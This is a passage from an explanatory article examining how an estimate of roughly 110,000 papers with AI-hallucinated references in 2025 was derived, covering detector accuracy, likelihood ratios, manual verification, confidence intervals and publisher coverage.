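People can discard wrong flags by hand, but they will not find an invalid reference that the software has passed, because they check only the flagged ones. Suppose each affected paper had one invalid reference. If the software caught 94% of them, GPTZero's rate on a set of difficult citations, 65 confirmed papers would imply about 69 affected papers. If it caught only 55%, as HalluCiteChecker did in Badalova and Mayr's test, they would imply about 119.

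## Telling AI errors from ordinary citation errors

If the software flags a reference and nobody can find the cited paper, AI may have invented the reference, but people were citing papers that don't exist long before ChatGPT.

Tay traced one such "ghost reference" and found papers dated 2019 and 2021 that cite it. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Tay thinks people probably mistyped a reference, merged two similar papers into one, or misremembered a paper. Others then copied the mistake. Google Scholar can make this worse because it creates records for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so an author who searches for the ghost reference finds a record that seems to confirm it. Yin's audit could also wrongly accept such a reference, since a reference passes if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing a work with that title.

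Researchers often copy references without checking them. Tay reports a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% pasted BibTeX entries into their papers unchecked. Authors also misspell names, swap digits in page numbers, and cite conference talks or local reports that no database indexes.

Whether AI caused a citation error can be disputed. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) describes a complaint that a book by a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University contained hallucinated references. The professor denied any fabrication and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes". Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

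### The 20,000 generated papers

Grounded AI used its 20,000 generated papers to collect citation errors that it knew came from AI. According to Morley, the company made the papers with the "ChatGPT API", worked out which citation errors are characteristic of generative AI, and classified the errors in published papers accordingly. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send prompts to the model automatically. If each paper had ten references, there would be 200,000 in total, and an error that affects one in a thousand would appear about 200 times.

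Having the model write whole papers is a sensible design because the errors arise without being requested. Fake references created on purpose, like those Khajavi and colleagues used to test CiteCheck, may not closely resemble those a model produces by accident while writing a paper.

An error is characteristic of AI only if people make it much less often, so the generated papers need to be compared with papers that people wrote without AI, such as a sample from before 2022. Morley's post doesn't mention such a sample, and it omits the model version, the prompts and the error rates.

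### How much one error proves

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of AI-made references with the error / share of human-made references with the error

In an invented example, 10% of AI-made references have a certain error, compared with 0.5% of human-made ones. The likelihood ratio is 10 / 0.5 = 20, so the error is 20 times as likely in an AI-made reference as in a human-made one.

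It is tempting to conclude that a reference with this error almost certainly came from AI. Whether it did also depends on how many references AI made in the first place, which statisticians express as the prior odds. The rule for combining the two is

odds after seeing the error = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If AI made 1% of all references, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 references and several starting points.

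| Share of references made by AI | AI-made, with the error | Human-made, with the error | Chance that a reference with the error is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 95% |

The same error, with the same likelihood ratio, can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence depending on the row, and nobody knows which row describes the papers of 2025.

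On arXiv, Yin found more hallucinated citations in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and the two were also correlated across subfields (r = 0.441). So if a paper reads as if an LLM wrote it, a checker could reasonably set higher prior odds that its citation errors came from AI. This can become circular, though, because a team that assumes AI use is common in computer science will attribute more of that field's errors to AI, and its results will then seem to confirm the assumption.

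A second error in the same reference list also makes an AI origin more likely. If the two references have the same origin and the errors are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 400, and prior odds of 1 to 99 become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. In practice the increase is smaller, because someone careless enough to get one reference wrong probably got others wrong too.

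### What AI-made references look like

Experiments on AI-generated references provide some data for the numerator of the ratio. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. They told each model to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words on each topic, with at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers contained 636 references.

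Walters and Wilder counted a reference as real if its title and authors both matched, or nearly matched, those of an actual work. Before calling a reference fabricated, they looked through the journal issue in which it should have appeared. This method produced the fabrication rates that Cohen and Yagel cite, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. The fakes were quite convincing, and only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that doesn't exist. Both models did particularly badly on book chapters, fabricating 70% of them.

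*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the DOI figures that Tech.co reported. Its experiment used GPT-4o in June 2025, which makes it closer to the papers Nature sampled. The model wrote six literature reviews, two each on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. One review in each pair was general and the other covered digital treatments.

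Both teams also recorded the errors in references to works that do exist:

| Error in references to real works | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 43% | 24% | 45% |
| Wrong authors | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Wrong title | 6% | 3% | 16% |
| Wrong year | 22% | 16% | 23% |
| Wrong volume, issue or pages | 34% | 13% | 28–30% for each |

The last column does not show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4, because Walters and Wilder chose broad topics of the kind first-year students write about, while Linardon and colleagues chose medical topics. Linardon and colleagues also counted wrong DOIs as errors, and these were the most common kind.

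Walters and Wilder call the numeric errors "distinctive" of ChatGPT, but they had no human-written papers for comparison, and people get numbers wrong too. GPT-4o gave the wrong pages for about 30% of the real works it cited. If human authors gave the wrong pages for 10% (an invented figure), the error would be only three times as common in GPT-4o's references as in theirs. An entirely fabricated reference is much stronger evidence. GPT-4o fabricated about 20% of its references, and if people fabricated one in a thousand, fabrication would be about 200 times as common in GPT-4o's references. Even if AI had produced only 1% of all references, a fabricated one would then have about a 67% chance of having come from AI.

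Yin's audit suggests that the author list can also help identify a hallucinated reference. Authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone with a publication record. These references also tended to list fewer authors and were less likely to put the senior author last, the usual order in many fields. By contrast, a person who mistypes a title normally leaves the real author list intact.

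### Which model, and which prompt

These rates can vary with the subject of the paper. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on depression but 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, a much less studied condition. Among references to real works, its general review of depression had no wrong titles out of 34, while its general review of body dysmorphic disorder had nine out of 21. The model wrote each review only once, so some of this difference may be chance. Even so, a set of generated papers used to help classify published ones would need roughly the same mix of subjects.

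Errors also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents produced by four AI systems and found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Asking for thirty recent peer-reviewed sources could therefore produce a different pattern of errors from asking only for a short introduction.

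Models also change quickly, and not always for the better. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 was significantly worse again, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. For literature reviews, however, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) found that by late 2026 recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely fabricated citations when given Walters and Wilder's prompts, though some still did.

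The missing model version is therefore an important gap in Morley's account. Researchers who published in 2025 mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. If Grounded AI used a newer one for its 20,000 papers, it may have learned to spot errors that differ from those in the 2025 papers. Even the right version of ChatGPT would not represent papers written with Gemini, Claude, or a tool that searches the web before citing anything.

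Authors, reviewers and editors also catch some AI errors before publication. An author who clicks on every DOI, for example, will delete references with dead links but keep fabricated ones whose links work. The errors that remain are probably subtler than those in an unedited ChatGPT paper, so a classifier based on unedited papers may miss some of them or mislabel them as careless human errors.

### When AI only formats the list

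Some authors say they chose their sources themselves and used AI only for clerical work. On 6 July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) retracted a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. According to *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; 李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese article on retractions over fake references, the journal explained that the two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke a separate journal rule.

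A PubMed ID is a serial number for one record in the PubMed database and contains no information about the paper's title or authors. A program can return the correct reference every time by looking up the number, but an LLM that doesn't look it up has to guess, and it will produce a reference that suits the topic of the citing paper.

If the authors' account is right, each fake entry replaced a real paper that they had found themselves. They could prove this by producing the original list of IDs. Their account would be worth checking because a formatting accident sounds better than letting a chatbot choose the literature.

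Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a similar defence. In a paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, five of the 17 references do not appear to exist, including a *Nature* article supposedly by Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. The paper's last author, who is also the journal's editor-in-chief, said that two colleagues had used ChatGPT only to check the references for mistakes. The journal's AI-text detector had found nothing. This would be expected if people wrote the text and AI altered only the references, but such detectors can also be wrong.

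A count like Nature's would treat these papers the same as one whose sources came from a chatbot, which seems fair because AI did produce the false entries. Cases are harder to judge when an author gives an LLM a complete, correct reference to tidy up. Because the model starts with the right title and authors, its errors should be fewer and smaller, perhaps a dropped author or a changed year. People make the same mistakes when they copy references, and papers written from scratch by ChatGPT are a poor guide to how often an LLM makes them when tidying.

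### Paper mills as a rival explanation

Paper mills are another possible source of fabricated references. The *Lancet* audit team wrote that more paper mill activity and changes in journal indexing might have contributed to the rise in 2024, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

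The team's argument that AI is responsible rests partly on timing. LLMs became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers took 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the team expected AI-assisted papers to appear from mid-2024. But the publication delay explains only part of the wait until mid-2024, because a paper submitted in January 2023 would normally have been published by that summer. Yin noticed the same late rise and suggests it may reflect the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically. This is plausible, but a rise that starts 18 months after ChatGPT's release fits the AI explanation less well than an immediate rise would.

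The distribution of fake references across papers is better evidence. A paper mill that filled its reference lists with unchecked AI output would produce papers full of invented references. In PubMed Central, Yin found that the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched had risen by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched had risen by 1.43 points. This looks more like many authors each accepting a few AI suggestions, although a more careful mill could produce the same pattern.

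A paper can also involve both AI and a paper mill, since mills can use ChatGPT too. 李 and 梅 describe a retraction that shows how causes can overlap. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* withdrew a paper in May 2026 because its author, an American high school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources without checking the references. The journal also reported evidence of manipulated peer review but declined to explain it. Manipulated review is a common sign of a paper mill, but it does not prove that one was involved.

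To show that a paper mill produced a particular paper, an investigator would need evidence of how the paper was made or sold. An advertisement offering authorship of it would be close to proof. Such advertisements exist, and Retraction Watch has linked to a report of publication offers for 1,700 papers. Unexplained changes to the author list after submission, or identical passages in papers by unrelated groups, would be weaker evidence. The best evidence that an author used AI themselves would be the chat history or dated drafts that show when the false references first appeared.

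Finding the same invented reference in two unrelated papers would reveal little about where it came from. A paper mill may have written both, ChatGPT may have given two authors the same reference, or one author may have copied the other's reference list.

Little of this evidence is in the published paper. A team that reads only publications can judge whether a reference looks like AI output, but will seldom learn whether the author, a colleague or a paid ghostwriter used the program. The accounts of Nature's analysis do not mention anyone searching for advertisements or asking authors for their drafts.

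## Confirming the flagged papers by hand

Software flags far more real references than invented ones, so a team that only counted flagged papers would mostly be counting false alarms. A wrong flag can also do real damage, since the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has rejected submissions after reviewers found references to works that don't exist. In its final checks, ACL then found such references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. When GPTZero scanned papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, one of its engineers verified every flagged citation by hand, according to Fortune (2026).

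According to DevelopmentCorporate's *AI Hallucinated Citations Are a 110,000-Publication Problem* (2026), an article for investors, Nature's team manually reviewed the 100 most suspicious papers and confirmed that 65 had at least one invalid reference. The figure of 100 appears in no other account, so it is less certain than the 65.

If it is right, the software ranked the papers well, because a 65% success rate is much better than the open tools would achieve on ordinary papers. But it would also mean that nobody checked the other 3,900 or so papers by hand, so any invalid references in them would have been missed. If one in five of the next 100 papers had contained an invalid reference, for example, checking them would have raised the count to 85. So the 65 is best read as a minimum for the sample, provided the reviewers were right about all of them.

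### What the 65 counts

The 65 is a count of papers, so between them they could contain 65 invalid references or several hundred.

Counting affected papers takes less work than counting invalid references because a checker can stop at the first invalid reference in each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), by the team behind HalluCiteChecker, describes a manual check of 2,950 computational linguistics papers. The checkers used this approach and found about 300 affected papers, but stopping early meant they couldn't tell how many invalid references those papers contained. It is unclear whether Nature's reviewers also stopped at the first invalid reference.

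The figure of 65 does not measure how many papers AI wrote. A researcher may have written every sentence and used ChatGPT only for the reference list, and a paper written entirely by ChatGPT would not count if all its references were real. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues audited more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related fields and found 69 with a reference they could not verify. They warn that such a reference does not show that AI produced the paper or that the paper is wrong, since the cause may be incomplete information, an unusual publication or a mistake.

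### Looking for the cited work

The accounts of Nature's analysis do not describe how the reviewers checked a reference. Morley's advice and the methods of other audits suggest a good procedure, which begins with the quickest test and ends with the most conclusive:

1. Follow the DOI or link, if there is one, and compare the title and authors of whatever appears with those in the reference.
2. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks.
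3. Open the cited journal at the stated volume and issue, and see what is on the stated page.

Before starting, the checker should read the reference in the published PDF, in case the software garbled it.

A real paper may turn up at any of these steps, but the third gives the best evidence that a paper does not exist. A title search may find nothing because the database doesn't include the paper. But a journal issue has a complete table of contents, and if a different article occupies the stated page, the reference is wrong about where the paper is. Waite, the hospital librarian, used this test on two references that a colleague could not find, then checked the rest of the list. Waite told Retraction Watch that the issues contained "completely different articles".

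The title search is still necessary because the author may have named the wrong journal. Anyone who looked for Kramer and Boelk's hospice paper only in the social work journal named in the reference would conclude that it did not exist, but searching for its title should lead to the journal that published it.

The Holder reference, Morley's physics example, lists the title "Momentum-space topology in materials" and the source *Nature Communications* 12, 2389 (2021). It has no DOI, so the checker goes straight to the title search and finds nothing similar.

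The third step is easier because *Nature Communications* numbers its articles instead of its pages. The number 2389 should therefore lead to a single article in volume 12, which is the correct volume for 2021. Morley could not find the cited paper in the journal and does not mention which article has that number.

The citing author might still have made an innocent mistake and garbled the title of one of Tobias Holder's real papers in the journal. A checker could test this by searching those papers for a similar title or the same article number, 2389. If the number matched, the reference would probably be to a real paper with the wrong title. Morley mentions no such match and treats the paper as non-existent, which is the reasonable conclusion on this evidence.

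A scientist named as the author of a cited paper can sometimes confirm whether the reference is real, because they would remember publishing it. DevelopmentCorporate reports that a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse received an alert about a citation in the *International Dental Journal*. The reference closely resembled one of the scientist's preprints, but it listed *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not resolve.

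Asking the author who cited the paper is less reliable, because the author's corrections may also contain false references. After Waite's complaint, the bowel surgery article's author sent Retraction Watch a corrected list of 21 sources, but the reporters could verify only four. A third list had 25 sources, all of which appeared to be real.

### When the checker cannot tell

A checker may not be able to reach a clear verdict on some references, such as those with translated titles or from hard-to-reach journals. If an author cites a Polish article under an English translation of its title, an exact search may find nothing even though the article is online in Polish. A checker who opens the right issue can probably recognise the article by its author and page number. But if the journal never put that issue online, someone has to find a library with a printed copy.

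Checkers therefore need three verdicts: the work exists, it does not exist, or they cannot tell. Without the third, they would have to guess about the Polish article, and a checker who tended to guess "does not exist" would find more fabrication in papers that cite foreign or older sources.

A paper belongs in the count of papers with fabricated references if at least one of its references definitely does not exist, even if others are unclear. A paper is unclear only if it has at least one unclear reference and no definite fabrication.

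Suppose the reviewers examined 100 papers, confirmed 65, cleared 20 and could not decide about 15. The result then depends on what they did with the 15:

| Treatment of the 15 unclear papers | Affected papers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unaffected | 65 of 4,000 | 1.6% |
| Leave them out of the sample | 65 of 3,985 | 1.6% |
| Count them as affected | 80 of 4,000 | 2.0% |

Leaving out the unclear papers gives almost the same rate as assuming that all their references are real, so the rate could be too low. It could instead be too high if the reviewers had already included 15 unclear papers in the 65, because only 50 would then be certain, or 1.25% of the sample.

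DevelopmentCorporate does not explain why the reviewers did not confirm the other 35 papers. The reviewers may have found that every suspect reference in those papers exists, or they may have given up on some. At most, all 100 papers would be affected, and the rate would rise to 2.5%. Reporting the number of unclear papers separately would let readers work out the range of possible rates.

### Why a Google Scholar entry is not proof

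Google Scholar's wide coverage makes it a natural place to search, but some of its records come only from other papers' reference lists. According to Tay, these records have "[CITATION]" before the title, usually no link to the text, and no abstract. Google Scholar also counts citations to them, as it does for any other record, and the ghost reference Tay investigated had 43.

Such a record does not prove that a work is fake either. Tay's blog posts have such records because scholarly papers have cited the posts and Google Scholar does not index them directly.

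Some references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections that Yin studied. A checker who accepts any Google Scholar entry as confirmation will therefore wrongly clear more invalid references each year.

Citations in other papers are also weak evidence that a work exists, because the people citing it may never have seen it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes eight articles, including one in *Corrosion Science*, that cited the same non-existent work to support specific statements, none of which had anything to do with the reference.

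Other tools can also make a nonexistent paper look real. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the ghost reference and got a reply that the paper existed, with a link to a journal webpage that only cited the same ghost reference. Some library systems also turn a link in a reference list into what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with an option to request the item.

*HalluCitation Matters* treats a cited work as not found if a search returns only the paper that contains the suspect reference. It makes sense to extend this rule and disregard any result that is only another paper's reference list. The checker should look for the work itself, or at least its page on the publisher's site. A record in OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar is better evidence than one in Google Scholar because, as far as Tay can tell, the first two don't create records for references they can't match.

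### How 464 suspects became 30

The computing education study *Testing Our Foundations* shows how many suspect references a careful manual check can clear. It started with 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021 and tried to match each reference to a record in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library.

They found a match for 39,620 references, but in 1,278 of these the authors' names seemed wrong. After removing cases in which the software had matched the wrong work, they had 828 left to examine. Most had an innocent explanation:

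- In 229 cases the library's data was wrong and the reference in the PDF was fine. Special characters were often to blame, as when the surname Chesñevar became "Ches nevar".
- Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references.
- A further 150 cited committee or working group reports, which authors cite in many different ways.
- In 36 cases the author had made a typing error or written "et al." in an unusual way.

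The other 225 had a real error in the list of authors, most often a missing name, and became candidates for the final check.

The remaining 73,968 references matched nothing in the library. The team selected the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education journal or conference and searched for their titles in Semantic Scholar. The team found no match for 239 of them, which brought the number of candidates to 464.

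The team then searched for each candidate by hand. It classified a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid matching record and the reference contained demonstrably false information. Missing details were not enough, so a reference that left out two authors but was otherwise correct did not count. One hallucinated reference gave the title of a real paper on online training for schoolteachers, but listed four wrong authors and placed the paper on page 974 of the conference proceedings, where no paper begins.

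Only 30 of the 464 candidates met both conditions, so counting every candidate would have made the problem look about 15 times as large.

The count of 30 is still a minimum because the team never searched for the other 73,064 unmatched references. It would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal, for example. The Nature count would have the same limitation if its reviewers looked at only 100 papers.

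The count also depends on how fabrication is defined. Of the 30 references, 13 were entirely invented. The other 17 gave a real paper's title with false details, and in every case at least some of the listed authors were wrong. A team that checked only whether the cited paper existed might have counted 13 fabricated references instead of 30.

Morley's *Diabetes* reference, a real paper with the wrong authors, is of the second kind. The computing education team would probably count it, since it counted a very similar reference with the correct title, conference and DOI. *CiteAudit* (2026), which describes a set of labelled references for testing citation checkers, would count it too, because its rules treat incorrect authorship as a hallucination. The reference would pass under the rule in *HalluCitation Matters*, which requires at least two key details to be wrong when a similar paper exists.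 All three rules are defensible, and some of the 65 papers may be in the count only because of references like this.

### What a second checker adds

People who check references by hand also make mistakes. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), interviewed Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit and began it after missing a fake reference. Topaz had used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary and had checked all the citations, knowing that such tools invent things. A journal editor then questioned one that the tool had inserted, and the paper it cited did not exist.

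The opposite mistake, condemning a real reference, matters more for a count of papers because one such error is enough to add a paper. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of real references, and a paper has five flagged references that are all real. The chance that the paper ends up in the count is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If two people check separately and a reference counts only when both reject it, the error rate for each reference falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The chance for the paper is then

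1 − 0.9975⁵ ≈ 1.2%

This assumes that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. If a journal has no website, neither will find the article. A second checker who reads another language or has access to a different library is therefore more useful than one who repeats the same searches.

It also matters which references the second person sees. In the computing education study, the second reviewer looked only at candidates that the first search couldn't match to a credible record. This guards against false accusations, but nobody rechecked fakes that the first person had wrongly accepted. For *CiteAudit*, at least two authors reviewed every reference independently and re-examined any disagreement together. They left out references they couldn't agree on, and later rechecked a random selection. That takes more work, but it can catch missed fakes as well as false accusations.

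The accounts of *Nature*'s analysis include no mention of a second checker. Grounded AI and *Nature* had opposite interests in the result, so it would have been good for each to review the suspect papers without seeing the other's verdicts. The number of disagreements would have shown how many of the 65 were hard to judge.

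## From 65 papers to an estimate for all of 2025

The last step of the analysis is a single multiplication. The sample's rate is

65 / 4,000 = 1.625%

and applying it to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives

7,000,000 × 0.01625 = 113,750

This fits the "more than 110,000" that The Slop reported. The Slop News' *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold*, a later article from the same AI newsroom, gives no total, but its rate of about 1.6% fits too. The sample contained slightly more than 4,000 publications, so the exact result would be a little lower, but it would still be above 110,000 if the sample had no more than 4,136 publications.

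Each of the 4,000 papers in the sample represents 1,750 of the 7 million publications, so reclassifying one paper changes the estimate by 1,750. If ten of the 65 papers were counted only because of borderline composite references, a stricter rule would lower the estimate by 17,500.

### How much could be chance

Another random sample of the same size would probably have contained a different number of affected papers near 65, such as 58 or 71. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range of possible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 samples.

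The simplest version takes the sample's rate and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 1.23% to 2.02%. But the standard error depends on the true rate, which nobody knows, and the simple version uses the sample's rate in its place. The Wilson interval avoids this shortcut and works better for rates close to zero. It includes every true rate for which a count of 65 would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count. The formula is

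(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the sample's rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With p = 0.01625 and n = 4,000, the interval runs from 1.28% to 2.07%, or from roughly 89,000 to 145,000 publications.

If the true rate were 1.28%, the low end of the range, a sample of 4,000 should contain about 51 affected papers, with a standard error of about seven. If it were 2.07%, the high end, the sample should contain about 83, with a standard error of about nine. The 65 papers found are about two standard errors from each of these numbers.

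The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It would be the same even if half of the 65 verdicts were wrong or the five publishers were unlike the rest. If the team drew its papers from only 200 journals, as in the earlier example, the interval would widen to about 81,000 to 159,000.

### Who says which number

The totals in circulation differ by a factor of ten or more. The table shows what each one would require.

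| Total | Where it comes from | Share of 7 million | Affected papers in a sample of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | A loose reading of "tens of thousands" | 0.14% | 6 |
| At least 20,000 | A strict reading of "tens of thousands" | 0.29% | 11 |
| More than 110,000 | The Slop and DevelopmentCorporate | 1.57% | 63 |
| At least 200,000 | Morley's "hundreds of thousands" | 2.86% | 114 |

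"Tens of thousands" is Nature's phrase, as quoted by Retraction Watch. The 10,000 figure is the smallest number the phrase could loosely describe, not a separate estimate.

The Slop gives the 110,000 figure along with the numbers behind it, and DevelopmentCorporate put the figure in the title of its article. The sentence Retraction Watch quotes from Nature doesn't include it, so it is unclear whether Nature presented 110,000 as its estimate or only as an indication of scale.

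Most readers would take "tens of thousands" to mean less than 100,000, although 110,000 technically fits. The vaguer wording has good statistical support because the lower end of the confidence interval is below 100,000, and so is any reasonable total for the five publishers alone. The accounts don't show whether Nature's journalists chose it for these reasons.

Morley's "hundreds of thousands" is well above the 145,000 at the top of the interval, and would need at least 114 affected papers in the sample, almost twice the number confirmed. Morley may have been counting something broader, since the post refers to papers with "hallucinated citation issues", which could include citations that give a real paper a bad DOI or the wrong journal. Morley may also have allowed for papers that the checks missed, or for higher rates at other publishers. The post does not show the calculation, so outsiders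 cannot check the number.

### What the lowest figure requires

A total of at least 10,000 is very hard to overturn. It requires only six affected papers in a sample of 4,000, so it would hold even if the true rate were eleven times lower than the sample's. Mistaken verdicts alone would bring the total below 10,000 only if the reviewers were wrong about at least 60 of the 65 papers.

The total would also exceed 10,000 if the sample didn't represent other publishers. If the five publishers accounted for 37% of the 7 million publications and nobody else published a single invalid reference, the total would still exceed 10,000 even if only 16 of the 65 cases were genuine. Retraction Watch reports a much lower rate from the *Lancet* audit for 2025, one paper in 458, but applying that rate to all 7 million would still give about 15,000 publications.

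A badly drawn sample could distort the estimate more than mistaken verdicts could, but ordinary unevenness between publishers would not produce an elevenfold error. In the earlier example with publishers A to E, taking equal numbers from each raised the rate from 1.3% to 1.6%. An elevenfold error would require something like deliberately choosing journals already known for fake references, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the team did this.

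### If other publishers have a different rate

The estimate of 113,750 treats the whole literature as if it had the same rate as the five publishers. To see how much depends on this, split the total into two parts:

N = 7,000,000 × [s × p1 + (1 − s) × p2]

Here N is the number of affected publications, s is the five publishers' share of the total, p1 is the rate among their publications and p2 is the rate everywhere else. If the five publish half of the total and the rate elsewhere is double theirs, then

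N = 7,000,000 × [0.5 × 1.625% + 0.5 × 3.25%] = 170,625

The table gives the results for other values, to the nearest thousand.

| Rate outside the five publishers | s = 0.37 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 42,000 | 57,000 | 67,000 |
| Half of theirs | 78,000 | 85,000 | 90,000 |
| The same | 114,000 | 114,000 | 114,000 |
| Double | 185,000 | 171,000 | 160,000 |

If the two rates are equal, the publishers' share doesn't affect the estimate. Otherwise, a smaller share gives more weight to the papers that nobody sampled.

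The three shares come from studies of journal articles. In *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era*, Larivière, Haustein and Mongeon (2015) found that the five most prolific publishers published more than half of the papers in Web of Science. The later figures, 59% for Web of Science and 37% for Dimensions, come from van Bellen and colleagues.

The lowest share, 37%, probably best fits a total of 7 million, which must include many small journals that Web of Science leaves out. Tens of thousands of journals run on Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. Van Bellen and colleagues found 56% of the active ones in Dimensions and only 1% in Web of Science. Even 37% may be too high, because they counted only articles with a DOI in journals with a registered serial number and removed some publishers of questionable journals.

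The table's top row is a minimum, because invalid references also exist elsewhere. Morley found an article on an Indonesian journal site that cites a 2022 paper by Maignan and Ferrell on corporate social responsibility. That paper does not appear to exist.

The other rows are harder to choose between. Large publishers screen references, which is one reason to expect a higher rate elsewhere. A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the company invests in technology and specialist staff, returns papers with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are problematic.

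Rejection seems to remove some of the worst papers. Yin examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators at the preprint server arXiv had rejected and found that their rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times that of accepted manuscripts. But an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through moderation.

The authors may matter as much as the screening. In all four collections Yin studied, people who cited hallucinated works had published fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central and 62.1% fewer on arXiv. Papers by single authors and small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated citations. Small journals plausibly publish more work by such authors, especially in the social sciences and humanities, where solo papers are common, but Yin did not test this.

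Other results make a doubling seem possible but not inevitable. Across the middle range of biomedical journals, Yin's rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% of references, so twofold differences are normal even among ordinary journals and can go in either direction. In the *Lancet* audit, one publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals, but that gap is a poor guide to the size of p2. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a raw comparison of publishers would mislead without adjusting for the number and types of papers each has in PubMed.

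If the five publishers account for 37% of papers, the estimated total falls below 100,000 when the rate elsewhere is about a fifth lower than theirs. It reaches 200,000 when the rate elsewhere is 3.6%, or 2.2 times theirs. Both rates seem plausible, so we can't tell from the sample alone whether the total for the whole literature is in the tens or the hundreds of thousands.

### What the 7 million includes

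The total number of publications is uncertain too, because it depends on what counts as one. The *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of scholarly publishers, counts 4.2 million journal articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025. *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (2025) counts 10.12 million publications in Crossref's database for 2024. The 7 million figure lies between these counts, and the accounts of Nature's analysis do not give its source.

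Applying the sample's rate to each total gives very different answers:

- 4.2 million publications would give about 68,000 affected ones.
- 7 million would give about 114,000.
- 10.12 million would give about 164,000.

This range is wider than the confidence interval, although the sample and the 65 confirmed papers are the same in all three cases.

The accuracy of the estimate depends most on whether the total contains the same kinds of publication as the sample. If the team sampled only research articles, but the 7 million also includes editorials, corrections and other items without references, the estimate is too high. For example, if a fifth of the 7 million have no reference list, the rate would apply to only 5.6 million publications and the estimate would fall to 91,000. No adjustment would be necessary if the team sampled every kind of item in proportion to its share of the total.

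A broad database can also count the same work twice, once as a preprint and again when a journal publishes it a few months later. If both versions contain the same invented reference, they add two to the total. That would be correct for a count of documents but misleading for a count of pieces of research.

Differences in the mix of article types probably matter less. According to Retraction Watch, review articles in the *Lancet* audit had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. Suppose the share of papers affected is also 57% higher for reviews. If reviews made up a fifth of Nature's sample but only a tenth of the 7 million, the estimate would be too high by about 5%, or 6,000 publications.

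The choice of total also affects the five publishers' share. Their output is the same however many other journals a database includes, so moving from a selective database to a broad one raises the total and lowers their share. Applying the 59% share from Web of Science to a total of 7 million would give the five publishers 4.1 million publications, almost as many as STM counts for the whole world. A 37% share would give them about 2.6 million.

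### Missed papers and mistaken verdicts

Errors in checking can push the estimate either way. A real reference that the reviewers wrongly condemned makes it too high, provided the paper has no other invalid reference. An affected paper that nobody noticed makes it too low. To correct for both, use

corrected count = 65 × share of the 65 that are right / share of affected papers found

If 95% of the verdicts were right and the team found 80% of the affected papers, the corrected count would be 65 × 0.95 / 0.8, or about 77. The estimate for the whole year would rise to about 135,000.

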